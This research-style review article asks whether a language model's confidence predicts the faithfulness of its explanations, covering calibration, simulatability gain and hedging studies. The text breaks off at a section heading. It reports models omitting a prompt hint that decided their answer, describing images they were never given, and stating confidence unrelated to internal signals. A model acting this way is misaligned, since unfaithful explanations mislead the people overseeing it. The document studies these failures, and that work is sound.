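# Whether a model's confidence in its own explanation predicts the explanation's accuracy

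## Explanations, confidence and what it means for one to predict the other

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a reason for an answer when a user asks for one, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers also use language models to describe the inner workings of other models. Any of these explanations can come with a measure of confidence: a percentage that the model writes down, the share of repeated attempts that agree, the probability that the model assigned to its own words, or a score on a test. People who rely on explanations would like high confidence to indicate accuracy. Whether it does depends on what the confidence is about and what counts as an accurate explanation, and different kinds of each are easy to confuse.

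Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one condition, the prompt included a hint that gave away the correct option. ChatGPT-5 scored 92% without the hint and 100% with it, and its explanations almost never mentioned the hint. The hint probably turned a wrong answer into a right one on about eight questions. Suppose that on one of these the explanation reads like a textbook and the model says it is 95% sure (the study did not ask for confidence figures). The answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the hint that produced the answer.

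### The kinds of explanation

A *self-explanation* is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) treats the chain of thought as one form of self-explanation, alongside lists of influential words and statements of what change to the input would have changed the answer. The chain of thought is still worth treating separately because it comes before the answer and so, unlike a reason written afterwards, can help produce it.

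Other explanations describe what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break these activations down into "features", each of which tends to be active on some recognisable kind of text. A *feature label* is a short description of what makes a feature active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "descriptions of visual attention or focus".

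Another language model usually writes a feature's label. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemini model reads snippets on which the feature is active to different degrees, or not at all, with the triggering words marked, and writes a description of at most twenty words. The same model then uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each of 50 documents. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity. Labels can be inaccurate. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* discusses a feature labelled as physical action or exertion that was active on the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". The text on which the feature was most active suggested a narrower category, verbs that take a part of the body as an argument.

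A description of activations covers what a model represents at one point in a text, rather than what one feature does in general. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation without being given a question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of such claims does not fall with training.

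"Accurate" means something a little different for each kind of explanation. A self-explanation is accurate if it gives the causes of an answer, a feature label is accurate if it picks out the text that activates the feature, and an oracle's reply is accurate if it matches what the activations contain.

### What a confidence can be about

The response doesn't indicate whether the 95% in the medical case refers to the answer, the medical reasoning, the explanation as an account of the model, or the state of the model itself.

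Most readers would take the 95% figure to be about the answer. On that reading it is reasonable, and if anything slightly low, because all three models scored 99% or 100% when the correct option was in the prompt.

A separate question is whether the written reasoning is sound, meaning that its medical statements are true and support the conclusion. A doctor could check that without knowing anything about language models. Sound reasoning and correct answers often go together, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Mirage*. They asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. In more than 60% of cases on average, the models described visual details anyway and expressed no doubt. The models kept 70–80% of their with-image accuracy on six standard benchmarks, so many answers were right even though the reasoning relied on images the models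 had not been given. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers should check confidence across the whole reasoning trace, because checking only the final answer misses errors in earlier steps.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what produced the model's behaviour, whether or not the answer is right. The medical response's reasoning may be excellent, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the line in the prompt that decided the answer.

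That leaves the model's internal uncertainty, meaning how settled the answer is inside the model. Under the practical definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a model that writes "I am confident" should be likely to give the same answer if asked again. With the hint in place, ChatGPT-5 would very probably pick the same option every time, so 95% is again a fair report.

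A written figure need not track the internal state, however. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates one direction in a model's activations that carries information about whether the answer is accurate, and another that governs the confidence the model writes. The cosine similarity between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04. (The "faithfulness" in that title is the match between written confidence and internal signal. Yona and colleagues use "faithful uncertainty" in much the same way. Neither phrase concerns whether an explanation gives the real cause of an answer.)

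The same 95% can be a good estimate for the answer, a defensible one for the medicine and an honest one about the model's internal state. It can still carry no information about the explanation, so a study that finds well-calibrated confidence in answers does not show anything about confidence in explanations.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation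 may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. Afolabi and colleagues ran a second condition in which the hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude 4.1 Opus followed the hint 80% of the time, and its explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases. When a model picks the wrong diagnosis and writes that it did so because of the hint, the answer is wrong, but the explanation is a good account of how the model reached it.

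The reverse happens without any trick in the prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one. That method is sound and gives the right answer, but it is not the computation Anthropic found.

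An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using it as evidence of faithfulness. They describe a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve because the highlighting in effect signals confidence in the answer. Yet every highlight would be false as a claim about what influenced the model. Real confidence figures could likewise rise with the accuracy of the answer and make an explanation seem accurate, while carrying no information about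 the explanation itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to treat the faithfulness of an explanation method as a yes-or-no question, because every explanation simplifies and so a counterexample will always turn up. They proposed degrees of faithfulness instead, and suggested that a method that is unreliable overall could still be usable on particular inputs if one could say "with some degree of confidence" that the explanation was faithful there. People now hope confidence scores will make this possible.

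### Checking an explanation without an answer key

We know the cause in the medical case only because Afolabi and colleagues put it there. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that for ordinary questions the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them. Human judges don't solve this problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

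Experiments can partly verify an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 response in 30. Even after 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, the team does not treat its written explanations as ground truth, because many probably miss something. It relies only on the measured effect of each edit.

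Research on faithfulness therefore uses substitutes, and four of them matter most:

- **Prediction of behaviour.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much better an observer predicts the model's answers on similar inputs after reading its explanation, a quantity known as simulatability gain.
- **Corrupted reasoning.** Experimenters cut a chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it, and see whether the answer changes.
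- **Planted hints.** Experimenters add a cue, keep the cases in which it changed the answer, and look for the cue in the explanation; Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that 12 reasoning models acknowledged such cues at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.
- **Planted secrets.** Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, use models trained to hide a particular word, so that an oracle's guess at the word is exactly right or wrong.

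Each substitute measures only part of faithfulness. An explanation that mentions a planted hint may still be wrong about everything else, and one that omits the hint may be accurate if the model would have given the same answer anyway, which was probably true of most of the questions ChatGPT-5 answered correctly with the hint. Each substitute also depends on assumptions about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg identify two, neither of which is strictly true: simulation tests depend on the assumption that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and tests that delete parts of the input depend on the assumption that those parts contribute independently.

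The choice of substitute can greatly change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which one training method gained 35 percentage points in a planted-hint setting and 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Confidence might therefore predict accuracy under one test but not under another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can predict accuracy in two senses. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the explanations in which it has 80% confidence are accurate. *Discrimination* is whether the model has higher confidence in accurate explanations than in inaccurate ones.

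The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts N items into M bins by their confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of accurate items, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect score is 0. The result depends somewhat on where one draws the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn.

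The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding ten points to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

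Suppose a model gives ten explanations, six of which are faithful, and a reviewer has time to act on five. Three ways of assigning confidence give very different results.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC | Faithful among the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 3 on average |
| 0.8 to five (four of them faithful), 0.4 to five (two faithful) | 0 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 0.99 to the six faithful, 0.90 to the four unfaithful | 0.35 | 1.00 | 5 |

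The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because it is always 60% and 60% of the explanations are faithful. But it can't help the reviewer choose between them. All 24 pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful explanation (6 × 4) are ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the reviewer would do as well drawing five at random.

With scores of 0.8 and 0.4, calibration is still perfect, because four of the five explanations scored 0.8 are faithful, as are two of the five scored 0.4. The faithful explanation has the higher score in 12 of the 24 pairs and the lower score in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. The scores of 0.99 and 0.90 separate the faithful explanations from the unfaithful ones completely, but a reader who took them literally would give each of the four unfaithful explanations a 90% chance of being faithful.

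*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) evaluates a baseline that, much like the constant score, marks every answer as correct. Because 81% of the answers are correct, the baseline scores 0.89 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, and beats a trained confidence scorer at 0.84. But its AUROC is 0.50, against 0.88 for the trained scorer.

The opposite pattern, poor calibration with some discrimination, appears in a study of mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9, and the ECE was 0.513. The probabilities were still apparently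 of some use for ranking the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher but only 5 of the other 70. Because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a method of proof, the AUROC could easily be inaccurate.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than confidence scores that match actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first, because calibrated scores can still fail to identify which particular answers are wrong. They find that AUROC for factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85.

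Yona and colleagues have the better case when the task is choosing between explanations. Good calibration may reflect only a constant score, like the one in the table, which cannot rank explanations. If a model ranks explanations well but its scores are too high, the scores can often be rescaled, given enough labelled examples. But those labels would have to show which explanations are faithful, and such labels are missing outside planted cases. Calibration may therefore be harder to achieve for explanations than for answers.

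Researchers have studied models' confidence in their answers for longer than their confidence in their explanations. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that large models give well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions, and Lin and colleagues trained models to state calibrated confidence in words. Progress since then has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 unpublished four-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

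ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That rests on a difference between the top two models too small to show at three decimal places, and the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination in any case. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence that accuracy and trustworthy confidence can part company, since several of them had reasonable accuracy.

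Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though most of the benchmarks in those reports have answer keys.

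## Confidence that models state about their own explanations

To find out whether a model's stated confidence predicts its explanation's faithfulness, an experimenter has to record the confidence and test the explanation. Mayne and colleagues did both, measuring simulatability gain in their main experiment and sorting the results by stated confidence in an appendix.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

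In the experiment, a model first answers a question that has two possible answers and explains its choice. Six of the seven datasets consist of short descriptions made from rows of a table. The model might have to judge whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed.

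A second model, the predictor, receives the question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. In the six tabular datasets, the new question comes from another row that differs in at most two features, which keeps the cases realistic. An earlier method that changes one feature at a time produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40 when Mayne and colleagues tried it. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors.

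Simulatability gain is the rise in the predictors' accuracy when they can read the explanation:

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so Mayne and colleagues also divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

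A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they mislead. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 28% (7.4 of a possible 26 points). All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

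Only a small part of this gain is evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from reading any competent argument for the answer. A borrowed explanation may still be partly accurate about the model's reasoning, since models often have similar reasons for the same answer.

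Explanations also reduce the predictors' bias toward predicting that an answer will change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different one in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. An explanation can therefore improve predictions just by making the answer seem unlikely to change.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after stating a similar principle. Depending on the model, all five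 predictors guessed wrong after seeing between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations.

Inconsistent answers explain some of these failures. If a model's answer to the same question varies between attempts, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling Qwen3-32B repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The real predictors reached 35.6%, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

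### Gains at each level of confidence

The prompt also asked each model to rate its confidence as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The table pools results from all the models and predictors. The normalised gains can be calculated from the accuracies.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Predictor accuracy without explanation | Predictor accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
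| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIGH | 161,265 | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.119 | 0.37 | 0.573 |
| MEDIUM | 229,999 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.102 | 0.32 | 0.581 |
| LOW | 7,862 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.678 |

As confidence rises, gain rises and the accuracy of the answers falls. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence predicts whether its explanation is faithful, but not whether its answer is correct. This would be surprising, since people usually treat stated confidence as a guide to whether the answer is correct.

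The case is weaker than the gains make it look. Predictors that had read the explanation were right 79.4% of the time at HIGH and 78.8% at MEDIUM, which is almost the same. About two thirds of the difference in gain arises because predictors did worse *without* the explanation at HIGH. Someone who is going to read the explanation anyway learns very little from the label. If one counts each correct prediction as a success, the figures in the table give the labels an AUROC of about 0.51, barely above chance. (This measures how well the reader does, rather than how much the explanation contributed.)

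Predictors did much worse at LOW, but models used that label for only 2% of predictions. A large share of those probably came from Qwen3-0.6B, since the confidence interval for its gain at LOW is unusually narrow, which implies many cases. Its explanations were the least helpful of any model's, so the drop at LOW may be due more to which model was answering than to the confidence it stated.

Results for individual models avoid that problem, and they are more encouraging for the strongest models.

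| Model | Gain at HIGH | Gain at MEDIUM | Gain at LOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.168 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.133 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.115 | 0.091 | too few cases |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.222 |

All eight proprietary models had a larger gain at HIGH than at MEDIUM, and the difference was large for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the ten open-weight models, five had a larger gain at HIGH and five at MEDIUM. Qwen3-8B's gain was largest at LOW and smallest at HIGH, though its figure at LOW is imprecise. Judging by the number of predictions per model, the results for models outside the GPT-5 family come from only the three weaker predictors. Explanations helped those predictors by about 11 points and the two stronger ones by about 5, so the differences between confidence levels might be smaller for a more capable reader.

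Differences between datasets could produce the trend even within a single model. The average normalised gain was 6.0% on Moral Machines and 42.8% on questions about diabetes. If a model reports HIGH confidence more often about diabetes than about moral dilemmas, its HIGH explanations will have larger gains on average, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones within either dataset.

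An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose explanations add 16 points on one dataset and 4 points on another of the same size, whatever the stated confidence. The model says HIGH on 80% of the first dataset and 20% of the second, and MEDIUM otherwise. The pooled gain is then 13.6 points at HIGH and 6.4 at MEDIUM. The 7.2-point gap is nearly as large as Claude Opus 4.5's 7.9, even though the stated confidence carries no information about individual explanations.

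Mayne and colleagues do not report gains for each confidence level within each dataset, so their results can't rule this out. The same kind of mixing could also explain why accuracy was highest at LOW. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, was right on 75% of the breast cancer questions but only 24% of those about a bank's marketing campaign.

The prompt also never specifies whether the confidence should concern the answer or the explanation. The model must give an explanation, the most important factors, any other relevant information, a confidence and an answer, sometimes with the answer first. A model asked to diagnose heart disease would most naturally rate its confidence in the diagnosis. Tanneru and colleagues did ask models how confident they were in their explanations, and the models gave nearly the same figure every time.

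If the ratings are about the answer, they could correlate with larger gains for a reason mostly unrelated to faithfulness. In a clear-cut case, a small change to the patient's details usually won't affect the diagnosis. Predictors tend to expect the diagnosis to change too often, and a one-sided explanation corrects this tendency. In a borderline case, the model may answer the new question either way, so even a perfect explanation won't help much. Confidence would then indicate how predictable the model is, whether or not the explanation gives its real reasons.

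Researchers could test this by sampling each answer several times and comparing explanations of equally stable answers within one dataset. Until someone does, the results for the frontier models justify further study but are a poor basis for trusting an explanation just because it is labeled HIGH.

### What a stated number reflects

In studies of factual questions, models appear to base their stated confidence partly on how famous the subject is. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Half concerned subjects with very high Wikipedia traffic and half very obscure ones. The models also saw a document containing a false answer. They wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

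Across all the questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with the subject's Wikipedia traffic, but among the obscure subjects alone, the correlation was −0.005. The models' ratings tended to be 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, without finer distinctions. Among the obscure subjects, confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with prior knowledge of the fact, judged by whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the document. This accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence.

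GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with how famous the subject was (0.312) than with whether the model knew the fact (0.211), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence correlated almost equally with both (0.384 and 0.387). GPT-4o's confidence therefore partly reflects the subject's fame.

Even this weak signal may be more useful than the reasoning that comes with it. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. After he removed phrases such as "the document says", the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model had given the same answer twice. For example, Claude twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other, with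 a confidence of 4 both times.

Jeripity Venkata recommends that people monitoring models pay attention to confidence rather than the argument, because on obscure subjects less confident models were more likely to follow the document. But the models rated their confidence after reasoning and immediately before answering. By then a model may already have chosen to follow the document, and a low rating may only reflect that choice. The recommendation also relies heavily on a number that is only weakly related to the model's knowledge.

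The results for Claude again show that pooling can mislead. Across all the conditions, the correlation between its confidence and its decision to follow the document was close to zero. On obscure subjects in two of the three conditions, it was −0.587. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to Claude confidently following the document when told to use its own knowledge, but the subset with the strong correlation includes that condition. The more likely cause is the condition that the subset leaves out, in which models had to answer from the document alone. Models followed the document about 98% of the time in that condition, and a high rating meant confidence in the document, which is not what it meant in the other two conditions.

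Stated confidence can also summarise the reasoning that comes before it. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B and varied the length of its reasoning. When the model answered immediately, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The AUROC was 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) and reached 0.88 with much longer reasoning.

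Better answers don't explain all of this improvement. On questions that only required recalling a fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. A separate model that read only the reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence scores. Podolak and Verma suggest that the stated confidence may simply summarise the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

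If they are right, stated confidence adds little for an overseer who has already read the reasoning. It is also a poor check on whether the reasoning is faithful. If a hint in the prompt decided the answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, a confidence score based on that chain of thought probably won't reflect the hint either.

Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden measure of its uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because a model could have such a measure and fail to use it when stating its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* provides evidence that this happens in smaller models. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 50 times. A weighted sum of the model's activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often it was right, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

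Researchers could also change the stated confidence directly. When asked how likely it was to answer mathematics questions correctly, Mistral-7B gave an average confidence of 65%. Adding a fixed pattern to its activations raised this to 99%, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 23%. In these runs, the model only rated its confidence and did not have to solve the questions. The questions were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty can't explain the shift.

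The earlier finding that accuracy and written confidence have nearly perpendicular directions inside the model needs some qualification, because it comes from comparing two fitted predictors. The experimenters also compared average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. With this method, the cosine similarity reached 0.26, a weak alignment, when the model only rated its confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means the two directions were opposed.

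*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* calls this "reasoning contamination". The result seems to contradict Podolak and Verma's finding that reasoning makes confidence more informative. Podolak and Verma's finding is the better guide for reasoning models because they tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained in extended reasoning, while the other study used a 7-billion-parameter model without such training. They also measured AUROC, which is more direct evidence than the angle between two directions.

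These experiments all concern confidence in answers, and none tests for an internal signal of whether a model has correctly identified its own reasons.

### Expressing uncertainty faithfully

Models also convey confidence through wording, as when they write "I think" or "definitely". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, say that a response expresses uncertainty faithfully if each claim sounds as certain as the model really is. For a response with claims $A_1,\dots,A_N$, the score is

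$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Here dec is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based on its wording, as estimated by a judge model, and conf is the answering model's own confidence, measured as the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim.

Suppose a model says without hedging that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give another year. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so the score is 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean 60% would raise the score to 1. The score doesn't depend on whether 1961 is correct.

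Conveying uncertainty accurately is one part of a faithful explanation. If a model was almost equally likely to choose either of two options, an explanation that presents an overwhelming case for one misdescribes how it decided. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily". That may have been right, but Mayne and colleagues could not tell, because their test uses only one answer to each question.

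To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the score so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. This baseline is too low, because a model could score about 0.75 by attaching the same half-confident hedge to every claim, without distinguishing claims it was sure of from claims it was not. It would get 0.75 because confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1 is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. The score therefore has the same weakness as ECE, and correlations between wording and confidence are more informative.

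The GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. They didn't hedge at all, even when their answers varied a good deal between samples. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one dataset, but the hedges were only weakly related to the model's actual confidence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study a year later, found similar problems across 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the model's confidence on a dataset was only weakly correlated with how decisive it sounded there (between −0.22 and 0.23). Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred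 the resulting responses 83% of the time.

Methods for making confidence match accuracy did not reliably help. One, which has a model first list relevant facts and reflect on them, cut GPT-4o-mini's score on questions about obscure subjects from 0.57 to 0.21. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that adjusts the model's probabilities without changing their order, sometimes helped and sometimes did slight harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need to check both how well confidence matches the facts and how well the wording matches the model's own state, since the first can improve while the second gets worse.

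Reasoning models are harder to assess because their confidence can change many times before they answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the confidence expressed in the wording of individual steps and compared it with three estimates of internal confidence. These estimates are based on the model's hidden states, its token probabilities, and how often it produces a consistent step when rerun from the same point.

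For the same reasoning, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence at individual steps was 0.445 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, 0.210 from hidden states and 0.163 from repeated continuations. Overall scores for two of the main models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, averaged between 0.66 and 0.78. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses. They also chose to divide the token-based estimate by 8 and cap it at 1, and a different scale would have changed the size of every gap between wording and confidence.

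Their comparison of models before and after reasoning training depends less on such choices. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of it trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. A Qwen2.5 model changed in the same way. The trained models hesitated and corrected themselves more often, but their hidden states didn't indicate lower confidence. They had probably picked up the hesitation as a style from the traces.

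Training on another model's reasoning does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.785 on a set of very hard questions, measured with token probabilities, compared with 0.546 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The trained version sounded more decisive and was less confident internally, so its wording matched its internal confidence more closely. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful about their uncertainty barely changed the reasoning models' average scores, although they did make the answers more accurate.

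Expressions of doubt in a chain of thought are weak evidence that a model is unsure. The other answers it considers may be better evidence. Podolak and Verma prolonged DeepSeek's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", so the word gave no information about DeepSeek's confidence. A separate model that read the reasoning could still reconstruct that confidence from the rest of the text, probably from the other answers DeepSeek had seriously considered.

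## Agreement among repeated explanations

Researchers can ask a model for its explanation several times and measure confidence by how often it gives the same one, instead of relying on the confidence it states. They either reword the question or let random sampling vary the response. The share of matching explanations is the *agreement confidence*, so an explanation given nine times in ten gets 0.9.

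The method works well for answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which taking the most common answer among 40 responses raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems to 74.4%, from 56.5% with one response. Correct reasoning keeps leading to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to many different ones.

### The argument from stability

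Agreement among repeated explanations is a sign of accuracy if two premises hold. The first is that a true explanation should stay stable, because the model's real reasons are the same however often someone asks. The second is that invented explanations should vary, because a model that makes up one reason could as easily make up another. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes tests that rely on the first premise, in which word-importance scores count as more faithful if they stay stable under small changes to the input.

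The first premise often fails because the reasons for an answer can change. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. If rewording a question changes how the model answers it, a faithful explanation should change too. Two true explanations can also differ because each is incomplete. If a diagnosis rests on a fever, a rash and a recent trip, one explanation may cite the fever and the rash while another cites only the trip.

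Stability can also be a bad sign. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Explanations that don't change when the weights do can't be about the model.

A safer premise is the weaker one that *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses, which treats stability as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. By this standard, a model's account of its own state is unfaithful if an irrelevant message such as "calibration complete" changes it while the task stays the same.

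### The first direct test

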